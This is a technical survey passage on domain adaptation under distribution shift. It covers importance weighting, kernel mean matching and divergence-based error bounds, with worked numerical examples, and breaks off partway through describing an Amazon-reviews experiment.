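# Domain adaptation by reducing distribution shift: methods, assumptions and limits

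## Training on one distribution and predicting on another

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on data from one distribution (the source) and used to make predictions on data from another (the target). For example, a hospital trains a system to find abnormalities in MRI images and then buys a new scanner, whose images look different. Or a company trains a spam filter on its current users' mail and installs it for a new user. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) opens with the spam filter example. People mostly agree on what spam is, even though each receives a different mix of mail, which is why we can expect adaptation to work. Labels (the correct answers people attach to examples) are plentiful in the source and scarce or absent in the target.

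Since about 2000, much of the research has tried to make the two distributions look alike so that accuracy on the source carries over to the target. Whether accuracy carries over depends on what has changed between them.

### Risk and ordinary training

Each input $x$ (such as an image, an email or a patient's measurements) has a label $y$. A domain is a joint probability distribution $p(x,y)$, which describes how often each input occurs with each label. In domain adaptation, both domains have the same possible inputs and labels, and only the probabilities differ. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) reserve the term "transfer learning" for the more general case where the possible inputs or labels may also differ, such as transfer from images to text.

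A hypothesis $h$ is a function from inputs to labels, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a cost on each prediction. The risk of a hypothesis on a domain is its expected loss there:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the risk, or error, is the probability of a wrong prediction. Source risk and target risk are the risk under $p_S$ and $p_T$, respectively.

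Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so training uses the empirical risk, which is the average loss over $n$ labelled examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, selects the model with the lowest empirical risk from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of models it can choose from. For example, $\mathcal{H}$ might be all linear classifiers, or every setting of the weights in a given neural network.

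There is good theory for why ERM works when training and test data share a distribution. For a finite class, Kouw and Loog give the standard guarantee that, with probability $1-\delta$, true error exceeds training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\log|\mathcal{H}|+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}$$

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 2.3 percentage points, and more examples shrink it further. But the guarantee covers only the distribution the examples came from, because it rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its expectation under that distribution.

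### One classifier and two groups

Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of cases from group A and 20% of cases from group B. If the source is half A and half B, its source error is $0.5\times 2\%+0.5\times 20\%=11\%$. If it is then used where 10% of cases come from A and 90% from B, its error rises to $0.1\times 2\%+0.9\times 20\%=18.2\%$, even though the model and the rule that assigns labels to cases have not changed. With more source data in the same 50/50 mix, the 11% could be estimated more precisely, but the estimate would still give no sign of the higher error.

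The gap of 7.2 points is a product: group B's share rose by 40 points, and the classifier does 18 points worse on B than on A. So the same change in the mix can do harm, do nothing or even help, depending on where the classifier makes its mistakes:

| Error on A | Error on B | Source error (50/50) | Target error (10/90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 11% | 18.2% |
| 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 20% | 2% | 11% | 3.8% |

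Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists this pattern as subpopulation shift: the task's rule is stable and the mixture of groups changes.

### What data the learner has

Two research problems share this setting but differ in the data available to the learner. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) defines unsupervised domain adaptation as learning from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. In domain generalisation, the learner receives labelled examples from several source domains and no data from the target.

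In the two-group example, if an input reveals its group, a learner with unlabelled target inputs can count that nine in ten belong to B and give B's source examples more weight in training (importance weighting). A learner in domain generalisation might instead have labelled data from five hospitals with five different mixes, and must produce a model for a sixth hospital it knows nothing about. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) conclude in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that such a learner has to assume that some regularity shared by the training domains will also hold in the new one. Domain generalisation methods differ mainly in which regularity they assume.

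### Three kinds of shift

Any joint distribution factorises in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The usual names for distribution shifts say which of these factors moved and which stayed put.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the probability of each label given an input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. The input is where a person lives, and the label is their answer. An interviewer on the main square meets mostly people who live in the crowded centre, and they tend to answer yes. Someone from the outskirts would answer the same way wherever the interviewer stood, but the sample contains too few such people. The two-group example is also a covariate shift, because the labelling rule stays the same and only the mix of cases changes.

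Under label shift, the label frequencies $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each label, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data with 0.1% pneumonia cases and then used during an outbreak in January. The outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change how it looks. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, explain the difference between label shift and covariate shift by how the training examples were selected, by label in the first case and by features in the second.

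Label shift normally changes $p(y\mid x)$ as well as $p(y)$, but methods built for covariate shift assume that $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector whose only input is whether the patient coughs. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 90% of pneumonia patients and 20% of other patients cough. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the probability that a coughing patient has it rises from 0.45% to 19%.

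Conditional shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and it takes two forms. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls both "concept shift". In the first, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the labels given inputs change. Kouw and Loog describe a prognosis system that sorts patients into "remission" and "complications", after which the people who assign the labels start to count further conditions as complications. Some correct labels therefore change even though the patients are the same. In the second form, the label frequencies stay the same but the inputs given labels change. The new MRI scanner is an example if the hospital sees as many abnormalities as before and each kind now looks different in the scans.

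Real shifts often combine several of these, and Kouw and Loog warn that learning may be impossible in the general case. Zhao complains that in practice people name a shift without checking whether their assumption about what stays stable is plausible.

### Why unlabelled target data cannot identify the shift

Unlabelled target inputs give information only about $p_T(x)$. Many joint distributions share the same $p_T(x)$, so these inputs alone cannot determine which kind of shift has occurred.

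In the cough detector example, suppose that about 20.1% of patients cough in the source and 23.5% in the target. Label shift explains the increase exactly if pneumonia has risen to 5% of patients, in which case a cough now means a 19% chance of pneumonia. Covariate shift explains it equally well. Perhaps another clinic has begun to send over its coughing patients, in which case a cough still means a 0.45% chance and pneumonia remains at roughly 0.1% of patients. The inputs given labels may also have changed, for example because a cold is making healthy people cough more. The unlabelled data show the same 23.5% in every case, so a doctor can't tell from them whether about one coughing patient in five has pneumonia or fewer than one in two hundred.

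Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. With these figures, label shift can only produce a coughing rate between 20% and 90%, so it could not explain a target rate of 10%. Covariate shift is compatible with any coughing rate. A change in labels given inputs, like the redefined complications, can leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, in which case the learner could not detect it by comparing inputs, however many it had.

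Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without assumptions about how $p(x,y)$ changes. Those assumptions have to come from knowledge of how the data arose or from some target labels. When the distribution of labels given inputs changes, Kouw and Loog hold that labelled target data is necessary, because estimating a conditional distribution requires observing both variables together.

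### Source error, discrepancy and a term nobody can measure

The research programme rests on an inequality that Ben-David and colleagues proved. Target error is at most the sum of source error, a discrepancy between the two input distributions, and the joint error $\lambda$, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. The learner can estimate source error from labelled source data and the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, but computing $\lambda$ requires target labels, which the learner lacks.

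A crude version of the bound works for the two groups. If the cases within each group are the same as before, no set of inputs has risen in probability by more than 40 percentage points, including the set on which the classifier errs. The labelling rule has not changed, so no third term is needed, and target error can be at most $11\%+40\%=51\%$. This is far above the actual 18.2% because the discrepancy is calculated for the worst case, in which the classifier's mistakes fall on the inputs whose probability rose most.

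When $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both domains, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier. Ben-David and colleagues regard small $\lambda$ as the relevant case for adaptation. Like their theorem, most of the learning bounds tabulated in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data. *ODD* (2025), a method for bounding a model's error under shift, has the same problem because it too uses only unlabeled data from the target.

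Researchers usually assume that the joint error $\lambda$ is negligible. For example, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a paper on classifiers that work through human-named concepts, assumes covariate shift, infers that one decision rule serves both domains, treats $\lambda$ as negligible and uses the divergence alone as its proxy. But a shared rule implies a small $\lambda$ only if the hypothesis class contains something close to that rule. If the true boundary is curved and the class contains only straight lines, $\lambda$ can be large even though both domains share the same rule.

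*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) calls the third term an irreducible constant and concludes that reducing source risk and discrepancy reduces target risk. But this only lowers an upper bound on target risk, and target risk itself can still rise or fall. *CLIPoint3D* (2026), which adapts models for three-dimensional point clouds, uses the same inequality to justify a loss that pulls the two domains together, and also tries to reduce $\lambda$. It matches the domains class by class, using the model's own predictions as target labels. This can help where the predictions are mostly right, but where they are wrong, it pulls together examples of different classes.

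### What "fixed source risk" means

Reducing discrepancy can't be the only aim, because a network can trivially eliminate it by mapping every input to the same point. The source and target features then have identical distributions, but the network has to give every input the same label, so with two equally common classes it is wrong half the time.

For this reason most methods keep a source loss in their objective. Ganin and colleagues train a network both to classify labelled source examples correctly and to produce features from which a second classifier cannot tell source from target. A weight sets the trade-off between these two goals. Their stated aim is to remove information about the domain while "preserving a low risk on the source".

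These methods account for source error, but they assume it can stay low while the discrepancy falls, an assumption referred to here as fixed source risk. It is plausible when the domains differ in something irrelevant to the label, such as the overall brightness of a scanner's images, because a network can discard brightness without losing accuracy. It is much less plausible when the same features carry information about both the label and the domain. For example, if a disease is far more common in the target domain, any feature that reveals the disease also helps to reveal the domain, so hiding the domain reduces accuracy.

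Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, argue that excess source risk is a significant way for such methods to fail. When training minimises empirical risk together with a penalty meant to encourage generalisation, the model can end up with more source risk than necessary, either because the penalty is wrong or because the joint problem is hard to optimise. They instead minimise the penalty only among models whose empirical risk is already optimal. They report significant improvements from applying this to three existing methods, which suggests that the usual joint training had not been keeping source risk as low as it could.

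Their constraint requires source risk to be fixed instead of assuming that it is, but this risk is an average. All three classifiers in the table have a source error of exactly 11%, yet their errors on the same target range from 3.8% to 18.2%.

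## Reweighting the training data: covariate shift methods from 2000

Importance weighting weights the source errors during training so that their average estimates target error. Shimodaira (2000) worked out the statistics of this idea in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, and most later work on covariate shift builds on that paper.

### Target risk as a weighted source average

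Write target risk as a sum over inputs and labels (an integral if the inputs are continuous), then multiply and divide by $p_S(x)$:

$$R_T(h)=\sum_{x,y}p_T(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}p_S(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

The factor $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is called the density ratio, or importance weight. The derivation assumes covariate shift, meaning that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both domains. It also assumes support overlap, meaning that $p_S(x)$ is nonzero at every input that occurs in the target. If the source had no cases from group B, the weight on B would be 0.9 divided by zero, and there would be no source data for measuring the classifier's performance on B.

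If the source is split 50/50 between A and B and the target is split 10/90, the weights are 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B. The classifier that errs on 2% of A and 20% of B has a weighted source error of $0.5\times0.2\times2\%+0.5\times1.8\times20\%=18.2\%$, which equals its target error. The same weights give target errors of 11% and 3.8% for the other two classifiers, so a learner who knows the weights can rank all three without target labels.

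### Estimating the ratio without the densities

Usually the learner has only a sample of inputs from each domain and must estimate $w$ from these samples. In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues (2007) argue against the obvious method of estimating both densities and dividing, because small errors in the source density can produce very large weights and the task doesn't require two whole densities.

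Their alternative, kernel mean matching, finds the weights directly. A kernel implicitly maps each input $x$ to a vector of features $\Phi(x)$. The method gives the $n$ source examples weights $\beta_i$ that bring their weighted average feature vector as close as possible to the average over the $m$ target inputs:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\,\Phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Phi(x'_j)\Big\|\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\beta_i\le B,\quad \Big|\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i-1\Big|\le\epsilon$$

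With a rich enough kernel and unlimited data, the solution is exactly the density ratio. Huang and colleagues tested the method on deliberately biased training samples drawn from benchmark datasets. It was more accurate than unweighted training in all 23 experiments and the most accurate method in 13, even though one of the other methods used the true sampling probabilities.

Kernel mean matching produces weights only at the source points, which makes it hard to tune the kernel by cross-validation. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, instead fit a function $\hat w(x)$, a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs. They choose the heights of the bumps to maximise the average of $\log\hat w$ over the target inputs, while requiring $\hat w$ to average 1 over the source inputs. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence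 (a standard discrepancy measure) from $p_T$ to its reconstruction $\hat w\,p_S$. Tuning needs no labels because researchers can evaluate the fit on held-out target inputs.

It is also possible to get the ratio from an ordinary classifier. Pool $n_S$ source inputs with $n_T$ target inputs and train the classifier to predict which sample each came from. The weight is then

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{\hat P(\text{target}\mid x)}{\hat P(\text{source}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{n_S}{n_T}$$

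With 1,000 inputs from each domain, group B contributes about 500 source and 900 target inputs, so the odds are 1.8, which is the correct value. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, trains a random forest for this purpose and clips the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles.

Clipping is used because the odds become extreme when the domains are easy to tell apart. This often happens in high dimensions, where the domains can differ in ways unrelated to the label, such as the brightness of a scanner's images. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore learns a small set of features that predict the response, then estimates the ratio on those features alone. If the features keep everything relevant to the response, the weighted risk still equals the target risk, and the weights vary less because inputs with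 the same features share one weight.

### What the weights cost

A weighted average is noisier than a plain one, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. The usual summary of this cost is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}$$

The weighted average is roughly as precise as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ examples from the target. For the 50/50 source, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=0.5\times0.2^2+0.5\times1.8^2=1.64$, so the effective sample size is about 61% of the actual size. If the source is 99% A and 1% B, the weight on B is 90 and $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is about 81. Ten thousand source examples give an effective sample size of about 123, because only about 100 of them come from B, which makes up 90% of the target.

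Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this into a guarantee for learning with known weights. If no weight exceeds $M$ and the hypothesis class is finite, then with probability $1-\delta$ target risk exceeds the weighted training error by at most

$$\frac{2M\left(\log|\mathcal H|+\log\frac1\delta\right)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\left(\log|\mathcal H|+\log\frac1\delta\right)}{n}}$$

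With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, as before, the formula gives 4.5 percentage points when there is no shift, which is looser than the 2.3 points guaranteed for ordinary training. The 50/50 source raises this to 5.8 points and the 99/1 source to 46. Better proofs could lower these figures but not remove the dependence on $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, because Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some hypothesis classes, the gap between the weighted error and target risk reaches $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]-1)/4n}$ with at least a fixed positive probability.

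Often there is no largest weight at all. If both domains are normal distributions with the same spread and different means, the ratio grows without limit in one tail. Cortes and colleagues show that learning is still possible if $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is finite, with a gap of at most

$$2^{5/4}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}\left(\frac{k\log\frac{2en}{k}+\log\frac4\delta}{n}\right)^{3/8}$$

where $k$, the pseudo-dimension, measures how rich the class is. The exponent is 3/8 where the bounded case has 1/2. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the gap takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. For normal distributions, the second moment is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 71% of the target's. In a simulation well below that threshold, weighted training still had an error near 50% with 5,000 examples.

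Practitioners often cap the largest weights, which lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias. In experiments by Cortes and colleagues, capping made no difference until it reached the top 1% of weights, and then performance got worse. They suggest that capping helps less when large weights are real and not the result of estimation error. In the same experiments, replacing each weight with the average over its quantile worked better than using the raw weights.

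Another compromise is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). With a power of one half, the 50/50 source behaves like a 25/75 mix, which is more than halfway to the target, and the effective sample size rises from 61% to 80%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on things the learner doesn't know, including how severe the shift is, how much noise there is and how wrong the model is.

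### When the model is right

The value of weighting depends heavily on how wrong the model is. Weighting can be pointless when the model is well specified, meaning that the model class contains the true $p(y\mid x)$. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that, with the log-likelihood loss, the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected loss at every input. It therefore has the lowest risk under any distribution of inputs, so weighted and unweighted training have the same optimal model, and the weights only add noise.

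Shimodaira had proved that unweighted maximum likelihood is the best weighted-likelihood method in this case as the sample grows. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to all possible algorithms. With $d$ parameters and a large enough sample, they show that the excess target risk of plain maximum likelihood is at most a constant times

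$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\left(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\right)\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

The Fisher information matrix $\mathcal I_S$ measures how precisely source data determine the parameters, and $\mathcal I_T$ measures how much an error in each parameter raises the target loss. Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the rate $\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/n$ by more than a constant factor over the whole class. The density ratio need not be bounded.

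The difference can be large in linear regression. If the source has ten independent standard normal features and the target has the same distribution with its mean moved by a distance of 3, the trace rises from 10 to $10+3^2=19$, so the shift roughly doubles the error bound. For the same shift, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=e^9\approx8{,}100$, and weighting would reduce 10,000 examples to an effective sample size of about one.

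If the model cannot represent the true relationship, however, training without reweighting can give the wrong answer no matter how much data it has. Huang and colleagues fit a straight line to data from the curve $y=-x+x^3$, with source inputs centred on 0.5 (standard deviation 0.5) and target inputs centred on 0 (standard deviation 0.3). The best line has an upward slope of 0.5 for the source and a downward slope of −0.73 for the target. More source data only brings the fitted slope closer to 0.5. *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (Gretton, Smola and colleagues, 2009) likewise reports that kernel mean matching helps most when the learned model is simpler than the pattern in the data.

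Weights may still be needed even when the model is flexible. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that very flexible models have high variance, so practitioners still have to choose how flexible the model should be. Cross-validation on source data, the usual way to make that choice, estimates source risk rather than target risk, so it needs weights too. Ge and colleagues counter that modern large models are approximately well specified. That may be true, but their theorem also assumes that the best parameters are essentially unique and that the Fisher information matrix is invertible, and large neural networks typically satisfy neither condition.

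### Networks that fit every training point

Weighting the training examples may have no lasting effect on a large network. A straight line has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. If a network classifies every training example correctly, it doesn't have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Changing the weights therefore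 affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

The same happened with BERT, a language model, on a paraphrase recognition task. The most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, though, and three or four passes are typical. Weights may therefore still work in practice if training stops early. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions.

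Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, as one would under label shift, rather than by an input density ratio, but the likely explanation for the weights' fading effect applies to both. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the points lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical account along these lines in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

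This is much less reassuring than the result for well-specified models, where weights are unnecessary because plain training already finds the right model. Here, training produces nearly the same network with or without weights, and that network may perform poorly on the target. When Byrd and Lipton weighted the test set to imitate label shift, weighted training helped early on, but the benefit then faded.

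### Kernel regression, where regularisation does the work

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study models that are flexible and well specified but have infinitely many parameters. In kernel ridge regression, the learner minimises squared error plus a penalty $\lambda_n\|f\|^2$ on the roughness of the fitted function. If the density ratio never exceeds $B$, the unweighted version achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The learner needs to know $B$ but not the ratio itself, because the right penalty shrinks as $B$ grows. For a standard family of kernels whose smoothness is set by $\alpha$, target error falls as

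$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2B\log n}{n}\right)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A shift of size $B$ therefore costs about as much as dividing the sample by $B$.

A natural alternative is plain ERM over all functions no rougher than the true one. Without a shift, it is as good as ridge regression, but Ma and colleagues construct covariate shift problems on which it is strictly worse. If $B$ grows as $n^{2/3}$, its worst-case error never goes to zero, while that of ridge regression does. In the finite-dimensional setting of Ge and colleagues, unweighted training was safe as long as the class contained the true function. Here the amount of regularisation must also suit the shift, and tuning it on source data alone does not ensure that.

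Weights become useful again when the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment $V^2$. In that case, Ma and colleagues get near-optimal rates by weighting the examples and capping the weights at $\sqrt{nV^2}$. The cap is loose. For 10,000 examples from the 99/1 source, it is about 900, ten times the largest weight. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing theory assumes a ratio that is either bounded or exactly known, and studies the case where it is neither. *TILT* (2026) uses a one-step training method that never estimates the ratio.

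### Weights in large models

In work on language models, "reweighting" means many things. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, separates weights on single examples from weights on whole domains such as web text or code. Many of the rules for setting these weights are heuristic. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), for example, a domain's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss. Compared with equal weights, this raised scores by 12.13 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by 0.84 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Weights can evidently matter in pretraining, perhaps because it usually ends long before a model fits every token. But the rule doesn't use a target distribution, so the result is not evidence for density ratios.

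*Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024) is closer to Shimodaira's idea. It sorts a general training corpus into clusters and weights each cluster by its frequency in specialist text divided by its frequency in the corpus. This is the two-group calculation with more groups. Using too many clusters makes the frequencies unreliable, while using too few gives dissimilar documents the same weight. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024) applies the approach at larger scale.

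Direct tests of density ratios have had modest results. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reweights synthetic pretraining tasks by a density ratio to make them approximately uniform. This helped a little under large shifts for one family of task distributions and made almost no difference for another. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) computes ratios from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and uses them to weight further CLIP training towards a chosen domain. The weights grow exponentially with one of the model's scale settings, so the paper reduces this setting from almost 100 to 10 to prevent numerical overflow. This is roughly the same as raising the ratio to the power of one tenth, which removes most of the correction.

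## The error bound of 2006-2010 and its later refinements

The error bound that Ben-David and colleagues developed between 2006 and 2010 uses a distance between the source and target input distributions instead of their ratio, so it does not require support overlap as importance weighting does. Many later bounds change one or two of its terms.

### Total variation

The simplest distance is total variation, which depends on the set of inputs whose probability differs most between the domains. Ben-David and colleagues define it with a factor of two, where $B$ can be any measurable set of inputs:

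$$d_1=2\sup_{B}\big|\Pr\nolimits_S[B]-\Pr\nolimits_T[B]\big|$$

The inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, so total variation limits how much their probability can change. If $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the labelling rules of the two domains, then

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+d_1+\min\big\{\mathbb E_S|f_S-f_T|,\;\mathbb E_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}$$

The last term measures how often the two rules disagree. The crude bound for groups A and B had the same form but used half of $d_1$, which is enough for the bound to hold.

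This bound has little practical use, partly because nobody can estimate total variation reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose a hospital measures 1,000 patients in each domain so finely that no value occurs twice. The set of the 1,000 source values contains the whole source sample and none of the target sample, so the estimated distance is 2, the maximum, even if both samples came from the same distribution.

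Total variation also counts differences that have no effect on the classifier. Suppose one laboratory's instrument records only the values 0.00, 0.02, ..., 0.98 and another's only 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99, each equally often. No value occurs in both domains, so total variation is again 2 and importance weighting is impossible. But a classifier that labels patients as ill when their value is above some threshold would behave almost identically in both laboratories.

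### Counting only the differences that matter to a classifier

Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only sets that a hypothesis in the class can pick out. The H-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal H}=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h(x)=1]-\Pr\nolimits_T[h(x)=1]\big|$$

For the two instruments and the class of all thresholds, the divergence is only 0.04, because the share of values below any threshold differs between them by at most 0.02. The divergence can also be estimated from samples if the class has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way.

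The error bound uses a closely related quantity, the HΔH-divergence, which compares how often two hypotheses disagree in each domain:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr\nolimits_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\big|$$

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, give a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are spread evenly over a narrow range, say 0.4 to 0.6, and target inputs over a wide one, say 0 to 1. In both domains the correct label changes at 0.5. The class contains every threshold, with either side as the positive one. Thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 with the same positive side disagree on every source input but on only 20% of target inputs, so the HΔH-divergence is $2\times0.8=1.6$.

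### The bound, step by step

Let $h^*$ be the hypothesis that achieves the joint error, so that $\lambda=R_S(h^*)+R_T(h^*)$. The proof compares the trained classifier $h$ with $h^*$ in three steps.

1. Wherever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. This is the triangle inequality for classification error:
$$R_T(h)\le R_T(h^*)+\Pr\nolimits_T[h\ne h^*]$$

2. By the definition of the HΔH-divergence, the rate of disagreement can differ between the domains by at most half of it:
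$$\Pr\nolimits_T[h\ne h^*]\le\Pr\nolimits_S[h\ne h^*]+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$$

3. Wherever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong:
$$\Pr\nolimits_S[h\ne h^*]\le R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$$

Putting these together gives

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda$$

The proof doesn't assume covariate shift or support overlap, and $\lambda$ accounts for any difference between the labelling rules. For the two instruments, half the divergence is only 0.02, so the bound is useful where importance weighting can't be applied.

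The bound can also be very loose. In the example of Zhang and colleagues, if training puts the threshold at 0.51 instead of 0.5, source error is 5% and target error is 1%. Since $\lambda$ is zero, the bound on target error is $5\%+80\%=85\%$.

The joint error $\lambda$ also sets a lower limit on target error, which is why Zhao warns that the bound is "not a magic transfer theorem". No hypothesis has a combined source and target error below $\lambda$, so target error is at least $\lambda-R_S(h)$. If $\lambda$ is 30%, a classifier with 2% source error has at least 28% target error, however similar the source and target inputs are.

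Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published a first version of the bound in 2006, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. It used the H-divergence, but the proof compared the two domains' probabilities of a set on which two hypotheses disagree, and the H-divergence doesn't generally cover such sets. The 2010 version closes this gap by using the HΔH-divergence.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

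The learner can estimate the H-divergence with the same kind of domain classifier that gives density ratios, trained on equally many inputs from each domain. If the best classifier in the class gets a share $e_S$ of the source inputs and $e_T$ of the target inputs wrong, the estimate is

$$\hat d_{\mathcal H}=2\,(1-e_S-e_T)$$

A classifier that does no better than chance gives a distance of 0, and a perfect one gives 2.

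If the domain classifier gets 10% wrong in each domain, the distance is $2\times(1-0.2)=1.6$. Half of that is 0.8, so the bound on target error is already 80% before adding source error and $\lambda$, while guessing between two equally common classes is wrong only half the time. At a source error of 5% and $\lambda=0$, the domain classifier would have to get more than 27.5% of inputs wrong in each domain for the bound to fall below 50%. This condition is hard to meet in high dimensions, where domains are often easy to tell apart.

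The estimate is also a lower bound on the quantity in the theorem, where an upper bound is needed, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally hard, so in practice researchers minimise a smoother loss and may miss a better classifier, which would have given a larger distance. Even the true H-divergence is at most the HΔH-divergence, which the theorem uses. In the threshold example, the best single threshold for telling the domains apart is at 0.6, with everything below it called source. It misclassifies 60% of target inputs and no source inputs, which gives a distance of 0.8, half the HΔH-divergence of 1.6.

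Sampling error is a further problem. When the divergence comes from $m'$ unlabelled inputs per domain, the theorem adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, $d=1{,}601$. With 5,000 inputs per domain and $\delta=0.05$ this term is about 9.7, when an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million inputs per domain.

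### Amazon reviews and biomedical text

Ben-David and colleagues therefore tested whether the bound rises and falls with the actual error, rather than using it as a numerical guarantee. They used Amazon reviews of apparel, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. Each domain had 1,600 labelled reviews and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled ones. The inputs were counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, and all classifiers were linear.

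Apparel was always the target. The learner also had some labelled apparel reviews and minimised a weighted sum of the two training errors:

$$\alpha\,\hat R_T(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat R_S(h)$$

*Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) had already given bounds for training that minimizes a weighted sum of source and target error, where $\alpha$ is the weight on target error. With a larger $\alpha$, the result depends more on the scarce target labels, so it is noisier but less affected by a source that may be misleading. Ben-David and colleagues compared how their bound and the actual test error changed with $\alpha$.

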